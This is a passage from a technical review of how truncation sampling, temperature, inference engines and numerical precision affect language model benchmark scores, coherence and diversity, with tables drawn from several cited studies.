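The branching factor fits these losses better than the division into base and post-trained models. The two models with a factor of 1.31, one base and one post-trained, lost nearly the same share, and the model with the highest factor lost the most. The exception is the DeepSeek model, which has the lowest factor but lost more than Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so each answer depends on many more draws. Five models are too few to establish a relationship, but we would expect this pattern if concentration causes most of the flattening.

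### Post-trained models that collapse

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen post-trained open-weight models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options, six models lost between 17 and 38 points from the lowest temperature to the highest. The other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48% to 10%, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 64%. Both groups included a model released in 2026. Qwen3.5-9B lost 29 points, and Gemma-4-E4B lost 5.

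The study includes no base models, but two of its models, Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, share a base model and differ only in their post-training. Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38, so how a model is post-trained can considerably change the size of the collapse.

La Rosa also ran ten of the models with greedy decoding and with top-k sampling at k = 40. Together with pure sampling, these give three points on an ordinary top-k curve at temperature 1. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro. For all but the three fragile models grouped with Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are averages over several levels of weight rounding.

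| Model | Greedy | k = 40, temperature 1 | Whole vocabulary, temperature 1 | k = 40, temperature 1.3 | Whole vocabulary, temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 43.3 | 39.7 | 26.8 | 7.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0 | 42.0 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 26.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 22.5 |
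| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5 | 46.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 45.3 |

At temperature 1 and k = 40, the four fragile models at the top keep 80% to 89% of their greedy accuracy, and the other six keep 91% to 103%. So models that collapse at high temperature also tend to have steeper top-k curves. But Hermes-3 keeps 81% and Llama-3.1-8B keeps 80%, so Hermes-3's advantage at temperature 1.3 does not show up in a top-k test at temperature 1.

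At temperature 1.3, sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens raises Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.0% to 26.8%. This recovers less than half of what the model lost relative to greedy decoding, so much of the loss must come from sampling among those 40 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B recovers 15 of the 26 points it lost, so tokens ranked below 40 account for a larger share of its loss.

Post-training often makes a model's quality score less sensitive to widening top-k, but does not guarantee that the score stays stable. Safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, may still change under the same sampling even when the score is stable.

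### What the failures look like

A model can lose accuracy by finishing with a wrong answer or by never reaching an answer. La Rosa separated these cases by checking whether each output stopped within its 1,024-token limit and contained an answer the grading program could read. In the six fragile models, the share of incorrect outputs that hit the limit or had no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. The share of finished but wrong answers stayed flat or fell.

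Coherent text can also hit the limit. OLMo-3 hit it on 47% of questions even at temperature 0.7, largely because it writes long answers. La Rosa therefore had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, label 152 outputs without knowing which model or temperature had produced them. Among the Llama-3.1-8B outputs that hit the limit, all eight from temperature 0.7 were coherent reasoning cut short, while all eight from temperature 1.3 were incoherent. In the published examples, the text starts sensibly but turns into a string of unrelated words partway through.

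An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how such a breakdown could reinforce itself. They replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, and the branching factor jumped in both base and post-trained models before generally falling again. A few bad draws may likewise spread out the next distribution and make further bad draws more likely.

Some of the fragile models were as accurate as under greedy decoding when they did finish their answers. At temperature 1.3, 79% of Llama-3.1-8B's properly completed answers were right, the same as with greedy decoding on the same questions. However, only 19 of its 150 outputs were properly completed, and those questions may be the easier ones. Hermes-3's completed answers were 16 points less accurate than with greedy decoding, so noise can reduce accuracy even when the output doesn't break down.

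These failures are more visible on some benchmarks than on others. On GSM8K, incoherent text usually contains some number, which the grading program reads as the answer and marks wrong. GSM8K solutions are also about half as long as MMLU-Pro answers, and only two of the thirteen models lost more than 12 points on GSM8K.

La Rosa used only 50 questions per benchmark, with three draws for each, and the MMLU-Pro questions all came from the business category. On 50 other questions from all 14 categories, Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points, Gemma-3-12B lost 7 and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6. The large differences between models appear in both samples, but gaps of a few points in the table could easily be due to chance.

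### Inference engine and numerical precision

The inference engine, the software that runs a model, can change the model's scores by as much as the decoding rule does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines using the same weights, decoding settings and hardware, and found that benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 points. By comparison, switching from greedy decoding to k = 5 lowers Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score by 4.8 points. Pape and colleagues also analysed 35,000 machine learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

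If the two models run on different engines, the engمine effects cannot be assumed to cancel. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared engines on three instruction-tuned models with about a billion parameters each. Scores changed between engines even under greedy decoding, and La Rosa notes that the size of the change depended on the model.

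Tiny rounding differences can change greedy output when two tokens have almost the same probability. Once a different token is chosen, everything after it follows from a different prefix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different greedy outputs across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Computing with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the problem considerably. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats on the same GPU, BF16 (7 bits for the fractional part of a number) and FP16 (10 bits), and finds that changing only the format makes greedy outputs diverge.

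These shifts affect retention because the greedy score is its denominator. If another engine had given Llama-2-7B-Chat a greedy score two points higher on GSM8K and left its sampled score unchanged, the model's retention would have been 91% instead of 98%. A tester should therefore use the same engine and number format for both models and for every k.

La Rosa checked whether the inference engine caused the collapse. The main runs used llama.cpp with rounded weights, and the check used Hugging Face Transformers with the official weights. Llama-3.2-3B lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro in the check, compared with 38 and 37 in the main runs. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed on both engines, but it lost 43 points on GSM8K with one and 30 with the other. The engine did not cause the collapse, though it may have affected its size.

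The main pattern also held when the weights were rounded more coarsely. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at all four rounding levels La Rosa tried, and none of the robust models in that comparison lost more than 12 points at any level. In Shi and colleagues' GSM8K results for Llama-2-13B, the base model's retention was 63% with 16-bit weights, 61% with 8-bit and 57% with 4-bit, while the chat model's stayed at about 100%.

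Truncation can magnify small numerical differences. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines how language models choose a whole number when asked for one. In one case, the most likely number had a probability of 0.579 on one hardware and software stack and 0.581 on another. Top-p sampling at 0.95 kept 5 of the 30 possible numbers on the first stack but 11 on the second, because tiny differences near the cut-off decided which ones stayed. Top-k sampling should be less sensitive at any single step, because rounding can swap two nearly tied tokens at the boundary but cannot change how many tokens are kept.

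## Open-ended writing, and comparing models at equal diversity

When a model continues a story or an article, quality usually starts low at k = 1 and rises as k increases, because greedy decoding (k = 1) tends to get stuck in loops.

### Repetition at small k

Holtzman and colleagues measured these loops in 2019 with GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. The model continued the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens under each decoding rule. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

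| Text | Repetitive outputs | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| k = 40 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 6.88 |
| k = 640 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 13.82 |
| Whole vocabulary | 0.22% | 0.28 | 22.73 |
| Human | 0.28% | 0.31 | 12.38 |

Self-BLEU is the BLEU score of each output with the model's other outputs as references, so a lower value means more variety. Perplexity here measures how unpredictable each kind of text is to GPT-2 Large itself.

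At k = 40 the loops have almost disappeared, but the outputs are still more alike and more predictable than human writing. Matching the human figures takes a k in the hundreds, far above the values in most robustness tests. However, Holtzman and colleagues saw signs of incoherence in text sampled with such a large k.

They also found that a phrase becomes more likely each time it is repeated. Greedy decoding therefore can't leave a loop once it enters one, while a random draw can break it.

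A small k also rules out many words that people would use. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding*, checked how highly several models ranked each next token in 1,000 human-written Wikipedia texts. With Llama-2-7B, the human-written token ranked first 47% of the time and in the top five 72% of the time, so the model could not have produced the other 28% of tokens at k = 5.

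### How the scores move with k

In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of k on open-ended text. Seven models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters wrote 256-token continuations of about 5,300 news articles, Wikipedia articles and books. The table shows averages over all models and datasets. The whole-vocabulary row comes from their runs at temperature 1 without truncation.

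| Text | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE | QText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.76 | 10.10 | 24.93 | 18.66 |
| k = 3 | −1.41 | 50.04 | 72.75 | 63.86 |
| k = 5 | −1.66 | 65.69 | 81.48 | 74.82 |
| k = 10 | −1.90 | 77.10 | 85.80 | 80.28 |
| k = 20 | −2.05 | 79.20 | 84.21 | 78.86 |
| k = 50 | −2.23 | 79.85 | 85.33 | 78.32 |
| Whole vocabulary | −3.07 | 93.27 | 91.17 | 83.30 |
| Human | −2.74 | 93.28 | 100 | 87.37 |

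Diversity is the share of two-word sequences in a continuation that are distinct, multiplied by the corresponding shares for three- and four-word sequences. It measures repetition within one text, so a model that wrote the same varied paragraph for every prompt would still score well.

Coherence is the average log probability that another model, OPT-2.7B, assigns to each token of the continuation. Greedy decoding scores highest because its repetitive loops are very easy to predict. Human text scores lower than the output at k = 50, so a lower coherence score does not always mean worse text.

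QText is the harmonic mean of diversity, MAUVE and rescaled coherence. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so greedy decoding gets only 18.66 despite its high coherence.

Most of the improvement comes by k = 10. The combined score then falls by two points by k = 50, but rises again with the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 may explain part of the dip, since it did worse at large k while most of the other models did well. Retention makes little sense as a measure on this task because the average QText at k = 10 is 430% of the greedy score.

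Five native English speakers also ranked continuations. Their 570 judgements had a correlation of 0.64 with QText and a very weak, statistically non-significant correlation with diversity alone.

### Why MAUVE rewards variety

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) starts from two errors a model can make. It can write text that people hardly ever would (low precision), such as loops, or miss text that people do write (low recall), which truncation can cause.

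To compute the score, a language model turns every human and generated text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. The share of texts in each cluster gives one distribution for people, P, and one for the model, Q. Because the KL divergence between them can be infinite, Pillutla and colleagues compare each distribution with a mixture of the two:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad \text{first error: } D(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda),\qquad \text{second error: } D(P\,\|\,R_\lambda).$$

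As λ varies from 0 to 1, the two errors trace a curve, with each divergence D rescaled to e^(−cD) for a constant c. MAUVE is the area under this curve and equals 1 only if P and Q are the same. A model that repeats one excellent paragraph scores badly because all its texts fall in a single cluster. MAUVE can therefore rise with k even if the average text gets slightly worse.

Human preferences don't always match MAUVE scores. *Momentum Decoding* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2022) tested a mostly greedy rule that penalises returning to earlier phrases. On stories, the rule scored 67.67 on MAUVE and top-p sampling scored 91.77, but human raters preferred the rule's text in 59% of comparisons and the top-p text in 40%.

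### Equal k is an unequal test

The same k can add very different amounts of variety to two models' output. For the spread-out and concentrated models in the earlier example, the table shows the exponential of the entropy after truncation, which is roughly the effective number of tokens the sampler chooses among.

| k | Spread-out model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
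| 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Even with the whole vocabulary, the concentrated model reaches only about 1.7, less than the spread-out model has at k = 2. A comparison at k = 20 therefore tests the spread-out model under heavy noise and the concentrated model under very little.

It is fairer to plot each model's quality against its diversity or entropy, with one point for each decoding setting, and compare the two models at the same level of diversity. This extends the equal-entropy control described earlier from a single level to a range.

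In this invented example, each model writes ten stories per prompt, and a reader counts how many are clearly different:

| k | A: quality | A: different stories | B: quality | B: different stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.0 | 76 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 78 | 2.5 | 75.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 72 | 4.0 | 75 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 62 | 5.5 | 74 | 2.5 |

Model A scores higher than model B at every level of variety that both reach, although B looks far more robust at k = 20, where it keeps 97% of its greedy score and A keeps 78%. A produces 2.5 different stories at k = 2 and scores 78, while B needs k = 20 to produce as many and scores 74. At 1.8 different stories, B scores 75, and a straight line between A's first two points gives about 79 for A. Above 2.5, the models can't be compared unless the tester also raises B's temperature.

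### From text GANs to human ratings

Caccia and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison to settle whether GANs wrote better text than maximum likelihood models. Earlier papers had mostly reported one quality score per model. Later ones added one diversity score, but the two scores often couldn't show which model was better. On news sentences, for instance, a GAN called SeqGAN scored 0.09 on BLEU and 0.27 on Self-BLEU, both based on sequences of up to five words. A maximum likelihood model at temperature 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41, so by these measures its sentences were better but less varied.

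Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at a series of temperatures and drew a curve through the results. Models trained by maximum likelihood did better than the GANs at every level of diversity. The GANs' entropy had also dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which helps explain why they had looked good on quality alone. Two follow-ups from 2019 used the same temperature sweep. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* also found maximum likelihood best, while *Training language GANs from Scratch* presented a GAN that came much closer to it.

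These studies used a weak measure of quality. Caccia and colleagues tuned the temperature until a model's sentences had the same BLEU score as real news sentences, but the model's sentences often made little sense.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, used human ratings instead, to compare decoding rules on a single model. They define the goal as

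$$G = Q + \lambda H,$$

where Q is the average human rating, H the entropy of the outputs, and λ the importance of variety for the task. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters continued 48 prompts by exactly 30 tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested top-k, top-p, temperature and a rule of their own at five settings each, with ten samples per prompt. Crowdworkers rated five continuations of the same prompt at a time, and the researchers turned these ratings into more than 38,000 paired comparisons.

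Pure sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest quality. At equal entropy, top-k, top-p and temperature were about equally good over a wide range. They differed only at low entropy, where top-p did best, then top-k, then temperature. The paper's own rule, which approximates applying temperature to whole texts, did worst throughout. The raters agreed only modestly (a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). Also, 30 tokens is too short to show most loops or slow breakdowns.

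*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* reached a similar result with a smaller GPT-2 trained further on news. Sampling with k = 500 and temperature 0.8 gave nearly the same quality and diversity as k = 30 alone. The paper also proves that removing the least probable token lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution, which means that a larger k gives higher entropy after the same prefix. So a tester can trace a model's quality–diversity curve by varying k, and varying the temperature should give nearly the same curve.

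### Base and aligned models on the same plot

Recent work applies the method to base models and their post-trained versions, which these papers call aligned models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt, grouped those with the same meaning, and scored quality with a reward model. Llama-3-8B gave 8.13 distinct answers with an average quality of 1.28, and its instruction-tuned version gave 2.58 with an average quality of 7.62. Neither model is better on both diversity and quality, so these two points can't show which has the better trade-off.

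Wang and colleagues summarise the curves with two measures, coverage (the area under a method's curve) and dominance (the share of the overall Pareto frontier that the method contributes). The Pareto frontier consists of the points where no available setting gives more diversity without losing quality. Switching between the two models from word to word did better on these measures than changing the temperature of either one. But the area under each curve doesn't show whether the curves cross. If they do, the better model depends on how much diversity the task needs.

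The result also depends on how diversity is measured. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, measure variety of wording with Self-BLEU and variety of meaning with the distance between sentence vectors. Ten paraphrases of one plot would count as diverse by Self-BLEU but not by sentence-vector distance. Earlier studies they cite found that temperature and top-k sampling mainly vary the wording. In their own tests on translation and summarisation, quality stayed fairly stable up to temperature 1 and fell sharply above it, while diversity generally kept rising. Some of that added diversity probably comes from errors, which also vary between samples.

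### When a flat curve is worth having

Many tasks, such as translating a contract clause, need only one good answer, so λ in Zhang and colleagues' formula would be close to zero. If a product fixes k at 20, model B in the example scores 74 and model A only 62. B also needs less tuning, because it works well at almost any k.

A user who controls the decoder can still get a score of 80 from A with greedy decoding, which is higher than B's score at any setting. The case for a flat model is stronger when its greedy output is also better. GOLD-s had the better greedy output on both tasks in Pang and He's experiment, and when a user needs only a single question or summary, that advantage can outweigh its loss of coverage.

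### What concentration costs when only the best answer counts

Variety becomes valuable again when a program can check the answers, as with unit tests for code. The system can then draw many answers and keep one that passes. The usual score is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct (this K is unrelated to the k in top-k). If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

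$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose a fully concentrated model solves 60% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@K is 60% for every K. A more varied model solves half the problems with probability 0.7 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1.

| Attempts | Concentrated model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 62% |
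| 10 | 60% | 83% |

The varied model is clearly worse with one attempt but overtakes the other model at the third. Preference training designed for diversity had a similar advantage on the hardest problems in one of the experiments described earlier.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how p changes with temperature for individual questions. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what story characters believe, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either greedy decoding solved it and p fell steadily from 1 as the temperature rose, or greedy decoding failed and p rose from 0 to a single peak before falling.

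Under greedy decoding, a model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so repeated attempts add nothing. Randomness can only lower p, the chance of a correct answer, on questions the model always gets right, and can only raise it on those it always gets wrong. If average accuracy stays flat as randomness increases, it may combine losses on some questions with gains on others, as the majority votes of Llama 2's chat version suggested.

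The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts, K. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success. Questions with a hardness far below K get solved at almost any reasonable temperature, and those far above K almost never do, so temperature matters most for questions with a hardness near K. Each fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best mixture of temperatures for at least some values of K, but choosing one temperature for each K recovered much of the difference. A model's score with one attempt per question at one sampling setting is therefore a poor guide to its score with a hundred attempts.

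These gains depend on a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Without unit tests or a similar check, the system has to choose among its own answers and may miss a correct one that appears once in a hundred attempts.

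## Experiments that separate bad draws from failure to recover

If a model's score stays flat as k grows, the score alone cannot show whether the model rarely draws bad tokens or recovers well after them. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. An experiment can change the draws by changing the sampling rule on a single model, or test recovery by changing the text that a model has to continue.

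### Changing the candidates while keeping the model fixed

Roush and colleagues tested 29 instruction-tuned open models with 1 to 122 billion parameters and logged how many tokens each sampling rule admitted at every step. In one experiment, eight models wrote 8,000-token texts under 22 settings of the sampling rules, at seven temperatures from 0.7 to 3. Across 133 combinations of setting and temperature, the typical number of tokens admitted per step had a rank correlation of −0.77 with the quality scores from gpt-oss-120b. No combination that typically admitted more than about 100 tokens per step produced usable text.

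This correlation mixes two effects. Under most rules, raising the temperature both enlarges the candidate set and gives more probability to the poorer candidates already in it. Only the second effect occurs under top-k sampling. In a smaller experiment with four models, quality at k = 50 fell from 4.8 out of 10 at temperature 1 to 1.4 at temperature 2, although the number of candidates stayed the same. Predicting quality therefore requires the candidates' probabilities as well as their number.

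At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made little difference on most benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, in which a model works as an agent to fix real bugs in software repositories. The table shows the percentage of issues that three Qwen3.5 models resolved with top-k sampling and with top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. Here n = 1, and the set of kept tokens usually contains only one or two tokens and does not change with temperature.

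| Model and number of issues | Top-k 50, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Top-nσ, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 100 issues | 37 | 3 | 0 | 36 | 45 | 51 |
| 27B, 50 issues | 60 | 14 | 0 | 62 | 60 | 72 |
| 35B-A3B, 50 issues | 62 | 18 | 0 | 68 | 66 | 58 |

The model's weights are the same across each row, so its ability to recover from a given mistake is also the same. Changing the draws alone takes the 27B model from 72% to 0%.

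At temperature 2, agents using top-k, top-p or pure sampling lasted only 3 to 9 steps. A single stray character can make a shell command unreadable, and the software running the agent ends an episode after repeated format errors. The zeros therefore reflect how often the agents wrote malformed commands, and are only weak evidence of how well the models could have continued if the software had let them. At temperature 1.5, top-k agents still resolved some issues despite averaging 15 malformed commands per episode.

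At temperature 1, top-k sampling with k = 50 did lower scores on LongProc, a benchmark of long structured outputs such as tables and travel plans, graded by fixed rules. Six models averaged 31.2% under P-less, 24.3% with k = 50, and 22.7% with the whole vocabulary. P-less keeps only tokens at least as probable as the chance that two independent draws match. In the same study's story-writing runs, it left a single candidate at 93% of steps, so it is close to greedy decoding. Measured against P-less, the loss with k = 50 is about four-fifths of the loss with the whole vocabulary.

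Changing k shifted the temperature at which quality collapsed but did not prevent the collapse. Across the 22 settings, only top-nσ with n of 1 or less kept its quality up to temperature 3, though min-p with a high threshold came close. In a similar sweep on LongProc with two models, scores were close to zero at temperature 2 for every value of k tested.

### Choosing the candidates before applying temperature

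Roush and colleagues reversed the usual order of temperature and truncation to separate the effect of a larger candidate set from the effect of flatter probabilities. They chose the candidate set from the probabilities at temperature 1, then applied the higher temperature only within that set. The table shows average quality out of 10 for four models.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2, usual order | T = 2, set chosen first | T = 3, usual order | T = 3, set chosen first |
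|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Choosing the candidate set first completely rescues min-p and P-less and partly rescues top-p. It has no effect on top-k, whose candidate set is the same in either order, so the small differences in the top-k row come from chance.

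Raising the temperature can make bad draws more likely even when the candidate set is fixed. Take the spread-out distribution from the earlier worked example, with k = 20 and only the top three tokens acceptable. The chance of a bad draw is 17% at temperature 1 and 50% at temperature 2, because the higher temperature shifts probability to the 17 bad candidates. If the set contained only the three acceptable tokens, the chance would be zero at both temperatures.

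Top-p with p = 0.8 selects those three tokens at temperature 1. At temperature 2, with temperature applied first as usual, it would select about 39,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, assuming that all tokens ranked below 20 are equally probable. Choosing the set before applying the temperature would avoid this. Real top-p sets at p = 0.9 and temperature 1 averaged 73 tokens, because many tokens qualified at some uncertain steps. This explains why reversing the order helped only partly.

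The reversed order also improved scores on LongProc, where no language model judges the output. With two Qwen3.5 models, it raised the score of min-p at temperature 2 from 15% to 25%. It raised the score of llama.cpp's default settings, which combine top-k 40 with top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, from 8% to 22%. A stable sampler can therefore include a top-k limit if another rule removes most of the 40 candidates when the model is confident.

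Roush and colleagues also tested a version of top-nσ that keeps at least the two most probable tokens at every step. At temperature 2, the second candidate helped stories leave repetitive loops, reducing the share that ended in one from 75% to 2% with no loss of judged quality. But it harmed coding agents, whose commands must be exact. Malformed commands at temperature 2 rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per episode, and the share of issues the agents resolved fell to 42% at temperature 1.5 and 22% at temperature 2.

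The extra candidate made almost no difference to stories at temperature 1, because it was often very improbable. If the second token is a million times less probable than the first, the sampler will almost never draw it. At temperature 2, the same token is only a thousand times less probable, and an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens will draw such candidates repeatedly.

### The same rule on different models

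Gemma-4-31B was the main exception among the coding agents. At temperature 1.5, it resolved between 49% and 55% of 100 issues under every rule tested, including top-p. When it wrote stories at that temperature, top-p typically kept one token per step, compared with 28,000 to 143,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's final logits keeps its distribution concentrated, but they did not test the cap separately. Gemma's steady results thus seem to come from its candidate sets, and can be explained without assuming that it recovers better.

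*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar contrast with k fixed at 20. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model and rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, top-k 20 | 75.4 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, min-k | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, top-k 20 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 79.1 | 0 |
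| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, min-k | 93.6 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 93.1 |

At temperature 3, Qwen3 keeps 99% of its temperature-1 score and Llama 3 keeps 13%. But Qwen3 solves nothing at temperature 10, so its result at temperature 3 doesn't show that it copes with noise in general. We would expect this pattern if Qwen3's token probabilities were more concentrated and it needed a higher temperature before its poorer candidates became likely. We can't rule out from the scores alone that it also recovers better from occasional mistakes.

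Min-k, the rule that Ding and colleagues propose, looks for the steepest drop in the sorted logits. If l₁ is the highest logit and l_V the lowest, it cuts after the rank i with the largest value of

$$w_i = \frac{l_i - l_{i+1}}{l_1 - l_V}\cdot\frac{1}{i}.$$

The factor 1/i gives more weight to drops near the top of the list. Changing the temperature divides every difference between logits by the same number, so the cut stays in the same place. A fallback keeps extra candidates when the logits are nearly flat. With min-k, Llama 3 loses less than three points between temperatures 1 and 10, which confirms that its collapse under top-k sampling came from candidates that a narrower set would have excluded.

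### Where in the text a bad draw matters

For 128 GSM8K problems, Ding and colleagues also had a language model mark where each output became incoherent. They report that under top-p and min-p, nearly all of the text was incoherent at temperatures of 2 and above. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, since Llama 3 still solved 63% of GSM8K problems under min-p at temperature 2. Much of the incoherent text may have come after the final answer, or from a few very long outputs. The measure also records only one onset of incoherence per output, so it is poorly suited to detecting text that goes wrong and then recovers.

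Marking where text becomes incoherent also misses mistakes that leave it fluent. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes by changing one token at a time. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic problems that it solves under greedy decoding. In one solution, greedy decoding continues "So the cleats cost" with 20 and reaches the correct total of 115. Replacing 20 with 30 leads to an equally fluent solution with the wrong total, 105.

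They define the risk of sampling at a given point as the expected loss of accuracy from drawing one token at random and then continuing greedily. If R(x) is the accuracy after greedy continuation from the text x, and R(x, v) is the accuracy when token v comes first, the risk is

$$R(x)-\sum_v p(v)\,R(x,v)=\sum_v p(v)\,\big[R(x)-R(x,v)\big].$$

The right-hand side separates the two causes of a falling curve: p(v) is how often the model draws token v, and the bracket is how much accuracy it fails to recover afterwards. A model that draws a bad token 10% of the time and then loses 4 points has a risk of 0.4 points, the same as a model that draws a bad token 1% of the time and then loses 40 points. Their scores are equally stable at this setting, but only the first model tolerates mistakes well.

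To estimate the risk at each position, Troshin and colleagues inserted each of the most probable candidates in turn and finished the solution greedily. They trained a simple classifier to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activations. Their sampler uses greedy decoding at those positions and min-p sampling everywhere else.

At temperature 1, the classifier chose greedy decoding at about 2% of positions on GSM8K, 10% on a variant with altered names and numbers, and 37% on harder pre-algebra problems. On a combined measure of accuracy and variety, the sampler scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30 on the three tasks, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.23 for top-k sampling. A rule that adjusted the temperature according to entropy scored 0.35, 0.36 and 0.24. Risky positions tended to have high entropy, but entropy alone can't distinguish a choice between two good phrasings from a choice between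 two totals.

A model's average concentration is therefore a rough guide to how much sampling will hurt it. A model could spread its probability over many tokens at most steps and still have a nearly flat curve if it were confident and correct at the few steps that decide the answer. However, the training data came only from problems that greedy decoding solves, so the risk labels omit cases where a random draw corrects a wrong solution.

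### Continuing from human, model-written and scrambled text

Researchers have long suspected that errors build up because maximum likelihood training shows a language model only text that people wrote, while during generation the model continues its own text. The proposed harm from this mismatch is called exposure bias. If exposure bias is serious, a model should write noticeably better after a human passage than after one it wrote itself, and the gap should widen as the passage gets longer.

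He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested both predictions in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens from the real article, from the model itself, or from the real article with its words shuffled. The model then wrote 20 more tokens by pure sampling, and they used BLEU to compare those tokens with real Wikipedia text.

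They also measured the error in the model's next-token probabilities directly. This requires knowing the true probabilities, so they trained a smaller model on text from a larger one and treated the larger model as the source of real text. The table compares the two kinds of altered passage with real passages as ratios, where 1 means no harm and higher values mean more harm.

| Measure and passage | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
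|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, model-written passage | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| BLEU, shuffled passage | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Next-token error, model-written passage | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Next-token error, shuffled passage | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

A model-written passage did almost no harm on either measure, and the harm did not grow with the passage's length. Shuffling reduced BLEU by only 6% to 10% but nearly doubled the error in the next-token probabilities. BLEU therefore doesn't capture much of the damage, partly because it compares the new text with a large pool of Wikipedia sentences and doesn't measure whether that text fits the preceding passage.

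Human raters also scored new text almost as highly after a model-written passage as after a human one. With 60-token passages, they rated its quality 3.59 out of 5 after model-written text and 3.61 after human text. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the scores were 4.42 and 4.51, and the gap at other passage lengths was between 0.06 and 0.11.

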